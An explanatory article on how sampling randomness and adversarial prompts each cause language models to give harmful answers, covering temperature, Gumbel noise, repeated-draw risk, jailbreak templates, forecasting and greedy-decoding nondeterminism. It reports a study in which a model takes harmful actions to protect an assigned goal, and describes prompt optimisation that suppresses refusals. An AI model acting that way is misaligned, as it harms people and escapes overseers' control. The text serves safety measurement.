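# Sampling randomness and adversarial inputs as distinct sources of language model failure

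## How a prompt becomes an answer, and three ways to count the risk

A large language model is a program that continues text, so it answers a prompt by writing one small piece at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice of each piece. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for the ingredients of a bomb, but harmful answers still occasionally come out. Sometimes a person types a plain request that the model would very probably refuse, and the random draw lands on the unlikely harmful answer. At other times someone has worked on the wording until the harmful answer is the likely one, and chance hardly matters. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe these as two axes of safety testing, the inputs that bring out harm and the spread of outputs for any single input. They note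 that most testing explores the input axis and samples only one or a few answers per prompt. Whoever runs the model sets the randomness and can switch it off, but the prompts come from outside.

### Tokens, logits and the decoder

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A logit is a raw score that can be negative and has meaning only in comparison with the other scores. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out that the same weights, input and numerical conditions always produce the same logits. Chance enters afterwards, in the decoder, the procedure that uses the logits to choose a token.

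The decoder begins by converting logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator picks. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a toy customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, their sum is about 19.13, and the leading token therefore gets 12.18/19.13, or 0.637. The same four logits give quite different probabilities at other temperatures:

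| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The pattern follows from the ratio of two tokens' probabilities. The sums cancel, leaving p_i/p_j = exp((z_i − z_j)/T), so the ratio depends only on the gap between the two logits divided by the temperature. The top and bottom tokens in the table are 3.5 logits apart, so the top one is about 33 times as likely at T = 1. Halving the temperature to 0.5 doubles the exponent to 7, which makes the top token about 1,100 times as likely.

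A sampling decoder then draws one token according to these probabilities or, equivalently, adds a certain kind of random noise to each logit and takes the highest. A greedy decoder always takes the highest-scoring token. As T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, except when tokens tie for the top score. If two tokens tie, the limit splits the probability evenly between them, whereas a greedy decoder applies a fixed rule, typically choosing the lowest index, and stays deterministic. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software that offers "temperature 0" handles it as a special case.

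Many decoders also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This matters for rare failures because truncation gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero, which softmax alone never does, however low the temperature. These settings are part of what *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) calls the decoding scheme, a map from logits to the next-token distribution. An operator can change the scheme without changing the model's weights.

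After each token the decoder appends its pick to the text, and the model computes fresh logits for the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) · p(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · p(y_L | x, y_1, …, y_{L−1})

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so an early token can raise or lower the probability of later ones. If an answer opens with an apology, a recipe is unlikely to appear twenty words later.

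### The harm probability of a single prompt

Now take all the answers that a judge would label harmful and add up their probabilities. The total is the harm probability of the prompt:

h(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over the harmful answers y

h(x) is the chance that one answer to x, drawn with a stated decoder, is harmful. Angell and colleagues call it query-risk, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Its value depends on the model, the decoder and the judge as well as the prompt, so a reported h is incomplete without the temperature.

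Nobody can compute h exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10^94 possible answers of only twenty tokens. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) treat the possible answers as a tree, explore the branches that look likely to turn harmful, and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on h, because any harmful answers they missed could only add to it.

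In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) grow a similar tree from the most probable tokens at each step. They tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set, and none of the models gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding. A test that used one greedy answer per request would therefore have scored all four the same, but the harmful share of the tree was 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

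### Average, repeated and worst-case risk

The simplest way to get from h to a risk is to average it over ordinary traffic, meaning the prompts that users send when nobody is engineering them. Multiply the average by the number of prompts and the result is the expected number of harmful answers. Angell and colleagues give the case of a million queries a day, each with a harm probability of one in a million, which yields one harmful answer a day on average. (The chance of at least one on a given day is lower, about 0.63. Their footnote treats the two numbers as roughly equal, but that works only when the expected number is well below 1.)

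An average of this kind can depend on a few prompts. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 paraphrases of each harmful question, and estimated h for every version. For the model Phi-4, a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an h of about 9 in 10 million. The most dangerous paraphrase, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", had an h of 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. The paraphrases were not meant as attacks, but a person who tries 25 of them and keeps the worst has begun to choose the prompt.

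Repeated-draw risk concerns one prompt that someone sends again and again. If each answer is an independent draw, the chance that at least one of k answers is harmful is

1 − (1 − h(x))^k

which is close to k·h(x) while that product is small and creeps towards 1 as k grows. The aggregate risk of Jones and colleagues generalises this to many different prompts with one draw each: 1 minus the product of all the (1 − h(x_i)). The effect is easy to see in real models. Angell and colleagues sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully under greedy decoding. After 10,000 samples per request at T = 1, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

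The third quantity is the worst-case harm probability, the largest h(x) over every prompt a user could send. No one can search every prompt, so any measured value is a lower bound. Kapoor and colleagues record the largest share of harmful responses to any prompt an attacker has found within a given number of queries. With eighteen stock jailbreak templates, this figure rises from 0.004 to 0.907 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jones and colleagues instead define "worst-query risk" as the maximum over n prompts drawn from some distribution. This measures the risk from prompts that arrive by chance, and an attacker who adapts to each refusal can find worse ones.

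All three risks depend on h, which depends on the decoder, so changing the temperature changes all of them. The decoder does not affect the set of prompts over which the worst case is taken. The prompt-writer controls x, and the person sending requests also controls k, up to any limit the provider sets on repeats. Under greedy decoding, every repeat returns the same answer, so k has no effect and h(x) can only be 0 or 1. The worst-case risk is then 1 if any prompt in the set has a harmful greedy answer.

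### An example with two choices

Suppose everything turns on the first token. The model has two options there, one that opens a refusal and one that opens compliance, and suppose further that compliance always ends in harm and refusal never does. Write Δ for the logit gap, the refusal's logit minus the compliance's logit. Softmax over two tokens gives compliance the probability exp(z_c/T) / (exp(z_c/T) + exp(z_r/T)), and dividing top and bottom by exp(z_c/T) leaves

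h = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ/T))

Take an ordinary prompt with Δ = 7, a comfortable lead for refusal, and a chosen prompt whose wording has moved Δ to −1.

| Decoder | Ordinary prompt, Δ = 7 | Chosen prompt, Δ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.029 | 0.62 |
| T = 1 | 0.0009 | 0.73 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.0000008 | 0.88 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 |

For the ordinary prompt at T = 1, exp(7) is about 1,097, so roughly one answer in 1,100 is harmful. The chance that 1,000 draws include no harmful answer is 0.99909 to the power 1,000, or about 0.40, so the repeated-draw risk is about 0.60. At T = 0.5 the gap is effectively 14, h drops to about 8 in 10 million, and the repeated-draw risk would reach one half only after about 830,000 draws. Under greedy decoding, this prompt never produces a harmful answer, however many times it is repeated.

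With the chosen prompt, the same settings help the attacker. The wording has shifted the gap by 8 logits, which multiplies the odds of compliance by nearly 3,000 at T = 1 and makes compliance the leading token. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the leading token, so h rises from 0.73 to 0.88. Greedy decoding, which prevents the failure on the ordinary prompt, makes it certain here.

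Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. At T = 2, the chosen prompt still succeeds 62% of the time, so someone who can ask three times will succeed at least once with probability 0.95. The ordinary prompt is also 32 times as likely to cause a failure as it was at T = 1.

The average and the worst case can also move in opposite directions. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is the chosen prompt and the rest are ordinary. At T = 1 the average h is about 0.00098, nearly all of it from unlucky draws. Under greedy decoding it falls to 0.0001, all of it from the chosen prompt. An operator who watched only the average would see a nearly tenfold improvement and miss that the worst case had risen from 0.73 to 1.

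The gap in this toy model is a plausible size for a real one. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) compares chat models with the raw models they came from on 520 harmful prompts, and finds that safety training widened the gap between refusing and agreeing first tokens by an average of 5.0, 11.4 and 11.6 logits in three model families. The gap itself may be larger or smaller than these increases. Real refusals also tend to start in the same way. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of the 91 greedy refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct open with "I'm sorry, but I". *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) finds that the most effective prompt optimisation it studied worked mainly by suppressing refusals and did little to make the remaining answers more harmful. Moving Δ in the toy model has roughly the same effect.

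Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, come closest to testing the formula. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 dilemmas in which it had to either do something harmful or lose an assigned goal, and had it pick an option with a single token. The two-choice formula gives the probability of the harmful pick, with their margin as −Δ. They then placed each option in the transcript in turn and sampled the model's next action. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful token and about 3% of the time after the refusing token.

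If refusals to the ordinary prompt leaked at that 3% rate, h would be about 0.035 at T = 1 instead of 0.0009, and making only the first token greedy would hardly reduce it. The rate comes from one model in a tightly constrained task, with many refusals supplied by the experimenters, so it is not an estimate for chatbots in general. But it does show that the zero in the table depends on the assumption that a refusal, once begun, stays a refusal.

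Nazeri and colleagues' lower bounds give a rougher check on the temperature column. When Llama 3.2 3B is asked for the ingredients of a nitroglycerin bomb, the bound is about 4 × 10^−7 at T = 1 and about 4 × 10^−19 at T = 0.2. The formula predicts this kind of steep fall when the gap is positive. But for a question about robbing a bank, the bound is higher at T = 0.4 than at T = 1. The bound depends on which branches the search reached, so h itself may not have risen. Still, real answers contain many forks after the first, and at some of them the harmful branch may be the more likely one.

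Models that reason at length before answering fit the example least well. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) observe that a chat model that doesn't reason first has to decide whether to refuse before its first token, whereas in the four reasoning models they studied, the written reasoning influenced the outcome. Fixing one reasoning trace removed much of the variation in whether the model refused. These models settle whether to refuse somewhere within a long sampled text, so a single Δ at the first token of the answer leaves out most of the randomness that led up to it.

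## Failures caused by the sampler's own noise

The softmax formula divides each logit by the temperature. It is exactly equivalent to add random noise to each logit, with temperature setting the size of the noise, and pick the token with the highest total. This version makes it easier to see how a token with a much lower logit than the top one can still be chosen.

### Temperature as the size of the noise

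Give every token i its own random number g_i, independent of the others, from the standard Gumbel distribution. A Gumbel draw is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Then pick the token with the largest value of

z_i + T·g_i

Each token is selected with exactly its softmax probability at temperature T. Maddison, Tarlow and Minka (2014) prove this for T = 1 in an appendix to *A\* Sampling*. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*, extend it to other temperatures by showing that multiplying the noise by a factor has the same effect as multiplying T by that factor.

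The proof is short. Dividing all the scores by T doesn't change which one is largest, so write a_i = z_i/T and look for the largest a_i + g_i. Token k's noisy score has density exp(a_k − x)·exp(−exp(a_k − x)) at x. Any other token i scores below x with probability exp(−exp(a_i − x)). Because the noise terms are independent, we can multiply all of these together, which gives the density for token k winning with a score of x:

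exp(a_k − x) · exp(−Z·exp(−x)), where Z = Σ_i exp(a_i)

With the substitution u = exp(−x), the integral of exp(−x)·exp(−Z·exp(−x)) over all x is 1/Z, so the sampler picks token k with probability exp(a_k)/Z, which is the softmax formula.

A computer can make a Gumbel draw by taking a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln u). If the uniform numbers for the customer-service agent's four possible next tokens are 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.99, the noise terms are −0.19, 0.37, −0.48 and 4.60. At T = 1 the noisy scores are 2.31 for looking up the order, 1.72 for escalating, 0.52 for asking a question and 3.60 for denying the request. The agent picks the highest score and denies the request, which it does only 1.9% of the time at this temperature. At T = 0.5 the same noise terms are halved, so the scores become 2.41, 1.53, 0.76 and 1.30, and the agent looks up the order.

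In the two-choice example with a gap of 7, the sampler picks compliance when the noise on compliance exceeds the noise on refusal by more than 7 at T = 1, or by more than 14 at T = 0.5. Most software instead picks the token with a single uniform random number, which takes less computation but gives the same probabilities and therefore the same risk.

### Every string is possible

A draw from the Gumbel distribution can be arbitrarily large. For large x, the chance that it exceeds x is close to exp(−x), which is about 1 in 22,000 for x = 10 and about 1 in 485 million for x = 20. However far ahead the leading token is, noise can lift another token above it, so every token has a positive probability at any temperature above 0.

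A plain softmax sampler gives every token a nonzero probability. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the sampler can produce every finite string that fits within its length limit, including every harmful one. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes the absence of zero probabilities, in a footnote, as a common assumption in language modelling. The assumption fails for samplers that cut off unlikely tokens, such as top-k. It also fails for extremely small probabilities on real hardware, since 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything below about 10^−45 to zero.

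For any positive h, the risk of at least one harmful answer tends to 1 as draws are repeated, but whether this matters in practice depends on the size of h. Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day. If each has a harm probability of 10^−6, the model gives about a thousand harmful answers a day. If the probability is 10^−30, the expected wait for one harmful answer is about 10^21 days, roughly 200 million times the age of the universe.

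The chance of sampling a harmful answer is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers. That sum can't be inferred from the probability of a single answer, or from the fact that every harmful answer has a probability above zero. A 200-token answer in which every token had a probability of 1/2 has a probability of 2^−200, or about 6 × 10^−61. Ordinary answers are often this improbable, and the model still has to give one of them.

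So h has to be measured, and plain sampling quickly becomes impractical as h gets smaller. If n independent answers contain no harm, we can say with 95% confidence only that h is below about 3/n. Ten thousand harmless answers rule out values above about 3 in 10,000, and ruling out a harm probability of 10^−9 would take about three billion. For this reason, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes probabilities from 10^−5 to 10^−9 as too small for naive sampling to measure.

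Angell and colleagues get further with importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more likely. They sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe model writes a harmful answer one time in 10 and the original writes it one time in 100,000, each appearance counts as 1/10,000. The average weight over all the samples, with harmless answers counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of h. To keep the weights from varying wildly, they can blend the original model into the unsafe one, or have the unsafe model write only the opening tokens and the original write the rest.

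With this method they estimated probabilities around 10^−4 from 500 samples, and the estimates matched those from brute-force sampling, which used 10 to 20 times as many answers. The brute-force figures came from 10,000 answers per request, so the match can't confirm estimates much below 10^−4, such as their figure of 9 in 10 million for one question to Phi-4. Importance sampling can also underestimate the probability when the original model has ways of being harmful that the unsafe model rarely uses, because the sample will usually miss those answers.

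### How small chances add up

Small chances accumulate within a single answer, across repeated answers to one prompt, and across everybody who uses the model.

Let ε_t be the chance that the text first becomes harmful at token t, given that it has been harmless until then. The probability that an answer of L tokens is harmful is 1 − (1 − ε_1)(1 − ε_2)…(1 − ε_L). With a constant ε of 1 in 100,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a harm probability of about 1%. In real models, much of the risk is in the first few tokens, where the model either starts a refusal or doesn't, and the risk of a refusal doesn't grow in proportion to its length. Still, the chance that a model goes on to do the harmful thing after a refusing token, about 3% in Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, accumulates in this way over the tokens that follow.

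Repeated sampling of the same prompt has been tested the most. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports harmful answers to fixed prompts at every temperature it tried, and reports that three or fewer samples can miss them. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests within 10,000 samples. The other four models ranged from 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. The ranking also changed with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were level under greedy decoding. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer with few samples, but became the less safe of the two somewhere past 1,000 samples per request.

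Sampling a model repeatedly gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 unchanged harmful requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. One judge, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, found at least one success for every request. Two other judges found at least one for 80% and 50% of requests. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will flag at least one of 100 answers for about 63% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

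The figures from 10,000 samples are more vulnerable to false positives from the judge, because a much lower error rate could distort them. If none of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were harmful, the judge would have to wrongly flag about 1.3 in every 10,000 to produce the 74.0% figure. But the same judge found a harmful answer to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate there was at most about 0.2 in 10,000. Unless Llama's refusals are much harder to judge than Olmo's, most of the 74.0% reflects answers that were actually harmful.

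The last sum is over users. When the harm probabilities are small, the chance of at least one harmful answer across many prompts is close to 1 − exp(−H), where H is the sum of the individual harm probabilities. H is the same whether one person asks 1,000 times or 1,000 people ask once each. Consider again the service with a billion queries a day, and suppose that one query in 100,000 asks for something harmful and that the model refuses 99.9% of those requests. The service would then receive 10,000 harmful requests and give about 10 harmful answers a day.

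### How often a refusal changes with the draw

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often sampling randomness changes whether a model complies with a harmful request. Larsen gave four open models, with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, 876 plainly worded harmful requests from two public test sets, with no attack strings. Each model answered every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, for 70,080 answers in total in the revised version of the study. (A seed is the number that starts the random generator, so a new seed gives a new draw.) Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flips" if its answers don't all get the same label.

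Across all 20 answers, between 18.4% and 27.7% of requests flipped, depending on the model. Within a single temperature, where only the seed varies, the shares were these:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

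Flips mostly become more common as the temperature rises, as expected with larger noise. But they also occur at T = 0, where greedy decoding has no sampling noise. Larsen thinks the likely cause is rounding differences when graphics processors handle many requests at once. At T = 0, Llama's five answers were byte-identical for 73.4% of requests, compared with only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5. Some of the variation also comes from the judge, which ran at a temperature of 1. Among the requests where a check was possible, it gave different labels to byte-identical answers for 9 of 154 Qwen 2.5 requests and 1 of 643 Llama requests. Larsen treats the 9 as a lower bound on how many of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0 came from the judge alone.

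The headline range also depends on what counts as a change. If partial compliance counts as refusal, the average flip rate across the four models falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. When Larsen kept only answers on which Claude and a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed, the rate for the two models that both judges had labelled fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Much of the instability remains either way, but many of the flips are between refusal and partial compliance.

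Most of the unstable requests are not alarming. Larsen calls a request unstable when fewer than 16 of its 20 answers share the most common label. By this measure, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests (such as requests for passages from protected works) were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. These categories are rough because Larsen sorted the requests by keyword afterwards. Requests with obvious danger words were slightly more stable than the rest. Models' answers seem to vary most where people would also disagree about whether an answer does harm, so the flip rate is a poor measure of how often models give dangerous answers.

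Another result also counts against equating temperature with danger. Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature, T = 1. Larsen cautions that this may reflect less coherent answers that fail to engage with the request, rather than more robust refusal. The two-choice example suggests another possible explanation. More noise makes compliance less likely when it is the leading option, as happened with the chosen prompt in that example. Models complied with 45.9% of the copyright requests, so compliance may have been the leading option for a fair number of requests in the set. More noise would lower compliance on those requests and raise it on the firmly refused ones, but the small increases would hardly show with so few answers per request.

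Twenty answers per request are too few to measure rare failures. Across the four models, 454 of the 3,504 pairs of model and request produced full compliance at least once. Larsen calculates that the median expected wait for a compliant answer in those pairs is only two queries. But the group includes only pairs in which the model complied at least once in 20 tries, so it misses nearly all requests with a harm probability of one in a thousand. For the other 3,050 pairs, 20 answers without full compliance would rule out only harm probabilities above about 0.14, even if all 20 were independent. Larsen's numbers therefore describe requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, while Angell and colleagues, with 10,000 draws each, describe requests that the model nearly always refuses.

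### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A developer can also estimate what will happen over millions of prompts by testing a few hundred and extrapolating. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on the company's Claude models. They chose 19 dangerous questions about chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 different prompts meant to draw out the answer, and the researchers measured how likely each prompt was to succeed.

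They mostly avoided sampling. For each question they fixed one sentence containing the harmful information and had the target model compute that sentence's probability after the prompt, which takes a single pass. This misses answers that give the same information in other words. They also measured the probability of one key word given the sentence up to that point, which matters if an attacker can write the start of the model's answer. In a smaller test they sampled answers and counted those containing the key word. Of the three measures, this is the closest to the harm probability h, but it takes the most compute.

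Jones and colleagues convert each tested prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach each score, fit a straight line through the points, and extend it to shares too small to measure with the test set. Their forecast for the worst of n prompts is the score on the line at a share of 1/n.

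Suppose the best 1 in 100 prompts succeeds with probability 10^−6 and the best 1 in 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The tenfold increase in prompts divides the size of the exponent by 1.5, and if the scores follow a straight line, every further tenfold increase does the same. The size of the exponent falls from 4 to about 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and about 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast success probability for the best of 100,000 prompts is about 0.017, although no prompt in the test succeeded with probability above 10^−4.

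The justification for the line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum approaches one of three shapes as the sample grows. One is the Gumbel, whose upper tail is a straight line on this kind of plot. Choosing it over the other two rests on a looser argument by analogy with how regularly a model's errors shrink with more training. This Gumbel is unrelated to the noise terms g_i added to the logits, which are provably Gumbel, while the distribution of scores across prompts is Gumbel only if the fit is good.

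The method's forecasts for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, based on tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumed the scores followed a bell curve, was off by 2.4 orders. The first method's forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, so many of the rest must have been far off. They were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. For aggregate risk, with one answer per prompt, the errors were 1.3 orders for the first method and 2.5 for the simpler one. Aggregate risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to succeed.

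The smaller test, which used sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10,000 prompts per setting, went better, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. The cases that matter most to a developer are those where no tested prompt succeeds more than half the time but a later one does, and the forecast predicted 75% of them. The method also worked on prompts not written to cause trouble. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist being shut down. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

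These forecasts reflect differences between prompts as well as sampling noise. Sampling noise determines whether a prompt with a success probability of 0.01 succeeds on a given try. But the forecast worst prompt gets worse as n grows because a larger batch is more likely to include an unusually effective prompt. If all prompts had the same harm probability of 10^−6, the worst of a million would be no worse than the first, and only the aggregate risk would grow. Angell and colleagues found that paraphrasing a prompt can change h a great deal, so differences between prompts often account for more of the tail than sampling noise does.

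The method therefore requires test prompts that resemble the ones that arrive later. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution, and their largest forecasts cover only about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. They suggest drawing test prompts from past usage or a small trial release. Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentences with their own estimates of h and report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on unseen prompts, though extreme-value extrapolation still limits those predictions to prompts like those they tested. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. The training randomly splits each set of tasks into a small group for fitting and a large group that stands in for deployment, which builds in the same assumption.

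Ordinary users' requests next month will probably look much like this month's, so past usage is a reasonable guide to them. It poorly predicts the prompts of someone who reads each refusal and changes the prompt in response. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their misuse tests the prompt-writing model never saw the target's answers.

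## What greedy decoding removes and what it leaves

An operator can remove sampling randomness by lowering the temperature until the decoder always picks the most likely token. Barring ties, each prompt x then has only one possible answer, so h(x), the probability that the answer is harmful, is either 0 or 1. Repeating a prompt therefore adds no risk, and the average risk over ordinary traffic is the share of prompts whose greedy answer is harmful.

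Sampling at a low temperature can differ from greedy decoding when the top two tokens have nearly equal logits. With a gap of 0.1 logits, the model still samples the lower-scoring token about 27% of the time at T = 0.1, and T has to fall to about 0.02 before that rate drops below 1%.

Greedy decoding can prevent many of the harmful answers that repeated sampling would produce. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered five of 313 harmful requests harmfully under greedy decoding. With sampling, the count rose to about 230 after 10,000 tries. If greedy answers repeat exactly, the greedy count would still be five after as many tries.

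But in the two-choice example, greedy decoding also made the chosen prompt's likely failure certain, and enough such prompts can raise the average failure rate too. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 prompts have a harm probability of 0.001, the other ten have a harm probability of 0.6, and only those ten have harmful greedy answers. Sampling then gives about seven harmful answers on average per pass through the set, and greedy decoding gives ten.

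The greedy answer can also differ from what the model does most of the time. Suppose a model opens its answer with one of three refusing tokens, each with probability 0.2, or with a complying token that has probability 0.4. It refuses 60% of the time when sampled, but never under greedy decoding. In practice, greedy decoding probably misses compliance more often than it misses refusal, because refusals tend to begin with the same few words and compliant answers begin in many ways.

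Top-k and top-p (nucleus) sampling lie between full sampling and greedy decoding. In the two-choice example from earlier, the refusing token for the ordinary prompt has a probability of 0.9991 at T = 1. With top-p at 0.95, that token reaches the threshold alone, so the complying token is dropped and h is exactly 0. For the chosen prompt, the complying token has a probability of 0.73, so the decoder keeps both tokens and h stays at 0.73. With top-p at 0.7, it keeps only the complying token and h rises to 1. Truncation therefore acts like greedy decoding when one token has nearly all the probability and like sampling when the probability is more evenly split. In a real vocabulary, a top-k of 20 is a weaker filter, since a harmful token survives if it ranks in the top twenty.

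### Why answers still vary at temperature 0

A real server can give different answers to the same prompt even without random sampling. Computers store only a limited number of digits for each value, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because rounding discards the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Each logit is computed from sums of thousands of products, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits into blocks and processes in parallel.

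In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He traces the variation that remains under greedy decoding to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, split their sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. The computation is deterministic for a given set of requests, but a user who repeats a prompt can't see or control the other requests. He argues against the common explanation that parallel parts of the computation finish in an unpredictable order, because the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives exactly the same bits every time, and computing the next token normally involves no step that depends on which processor core finishes first.

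Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, for 1,000 tokens each. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

Rewriting the kernels so that they add in the same order at every batch size fixes this. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same, but generating them was slower. On one GPU running a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the default software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. Identical answers are guaranteed only for one combination of hardware and software, since a different GPU or library version may round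 differently.

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the approach. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how much it slows requests that share a machine. A batch of eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to about 415. Their alternative generates tokens with the faster kernels, then recomputes short stretches in a batch of fixed shape and rolls back to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of the requests needed no rollback.

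How much rounding matters depends on how close the logits of the top two tokens are. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same text through a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the gap between the two highest logits at 32,640 positions. Running the text alone twice, as a control, changed nothing. They repeated the test in three number formats, which differ in how many binary digits they keep.

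| Number format | Fraction bits | Typical change in the gap (logits) | Positions where the top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 23 | 0.000012 | 0 |
| fp16 | 10 | 0.011 | 45 |
| bf16 | 7 | 0.084 | 320 |

In another fp16 run, all 62 changes happened at positions where the top two tokens were within 0.05 logits of each other, and only 4.3% of positions were that close. Running this model in fp32 would remove the problem but would take roughly twice the memory and computation.

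Rounding changes logits much less than sampling noise does. At T = 1, the difference between two tokens' Gumbel noise terms has a standard deviation of about 1.8 logits, more than 20 times the typical change from rounding in bf16. Sampling at T = 1 overturns a refusal that leads by 7 logits about once in 1,100 tries, but rounding will not overturn it. So repeating a prompt at temperature 0 does not push the risk of failure towards 1 as repeated sampling does, unless the top tokens are nearly tied at some point in the answer. The rounding measurements come from a very small model, and larger models may differ.

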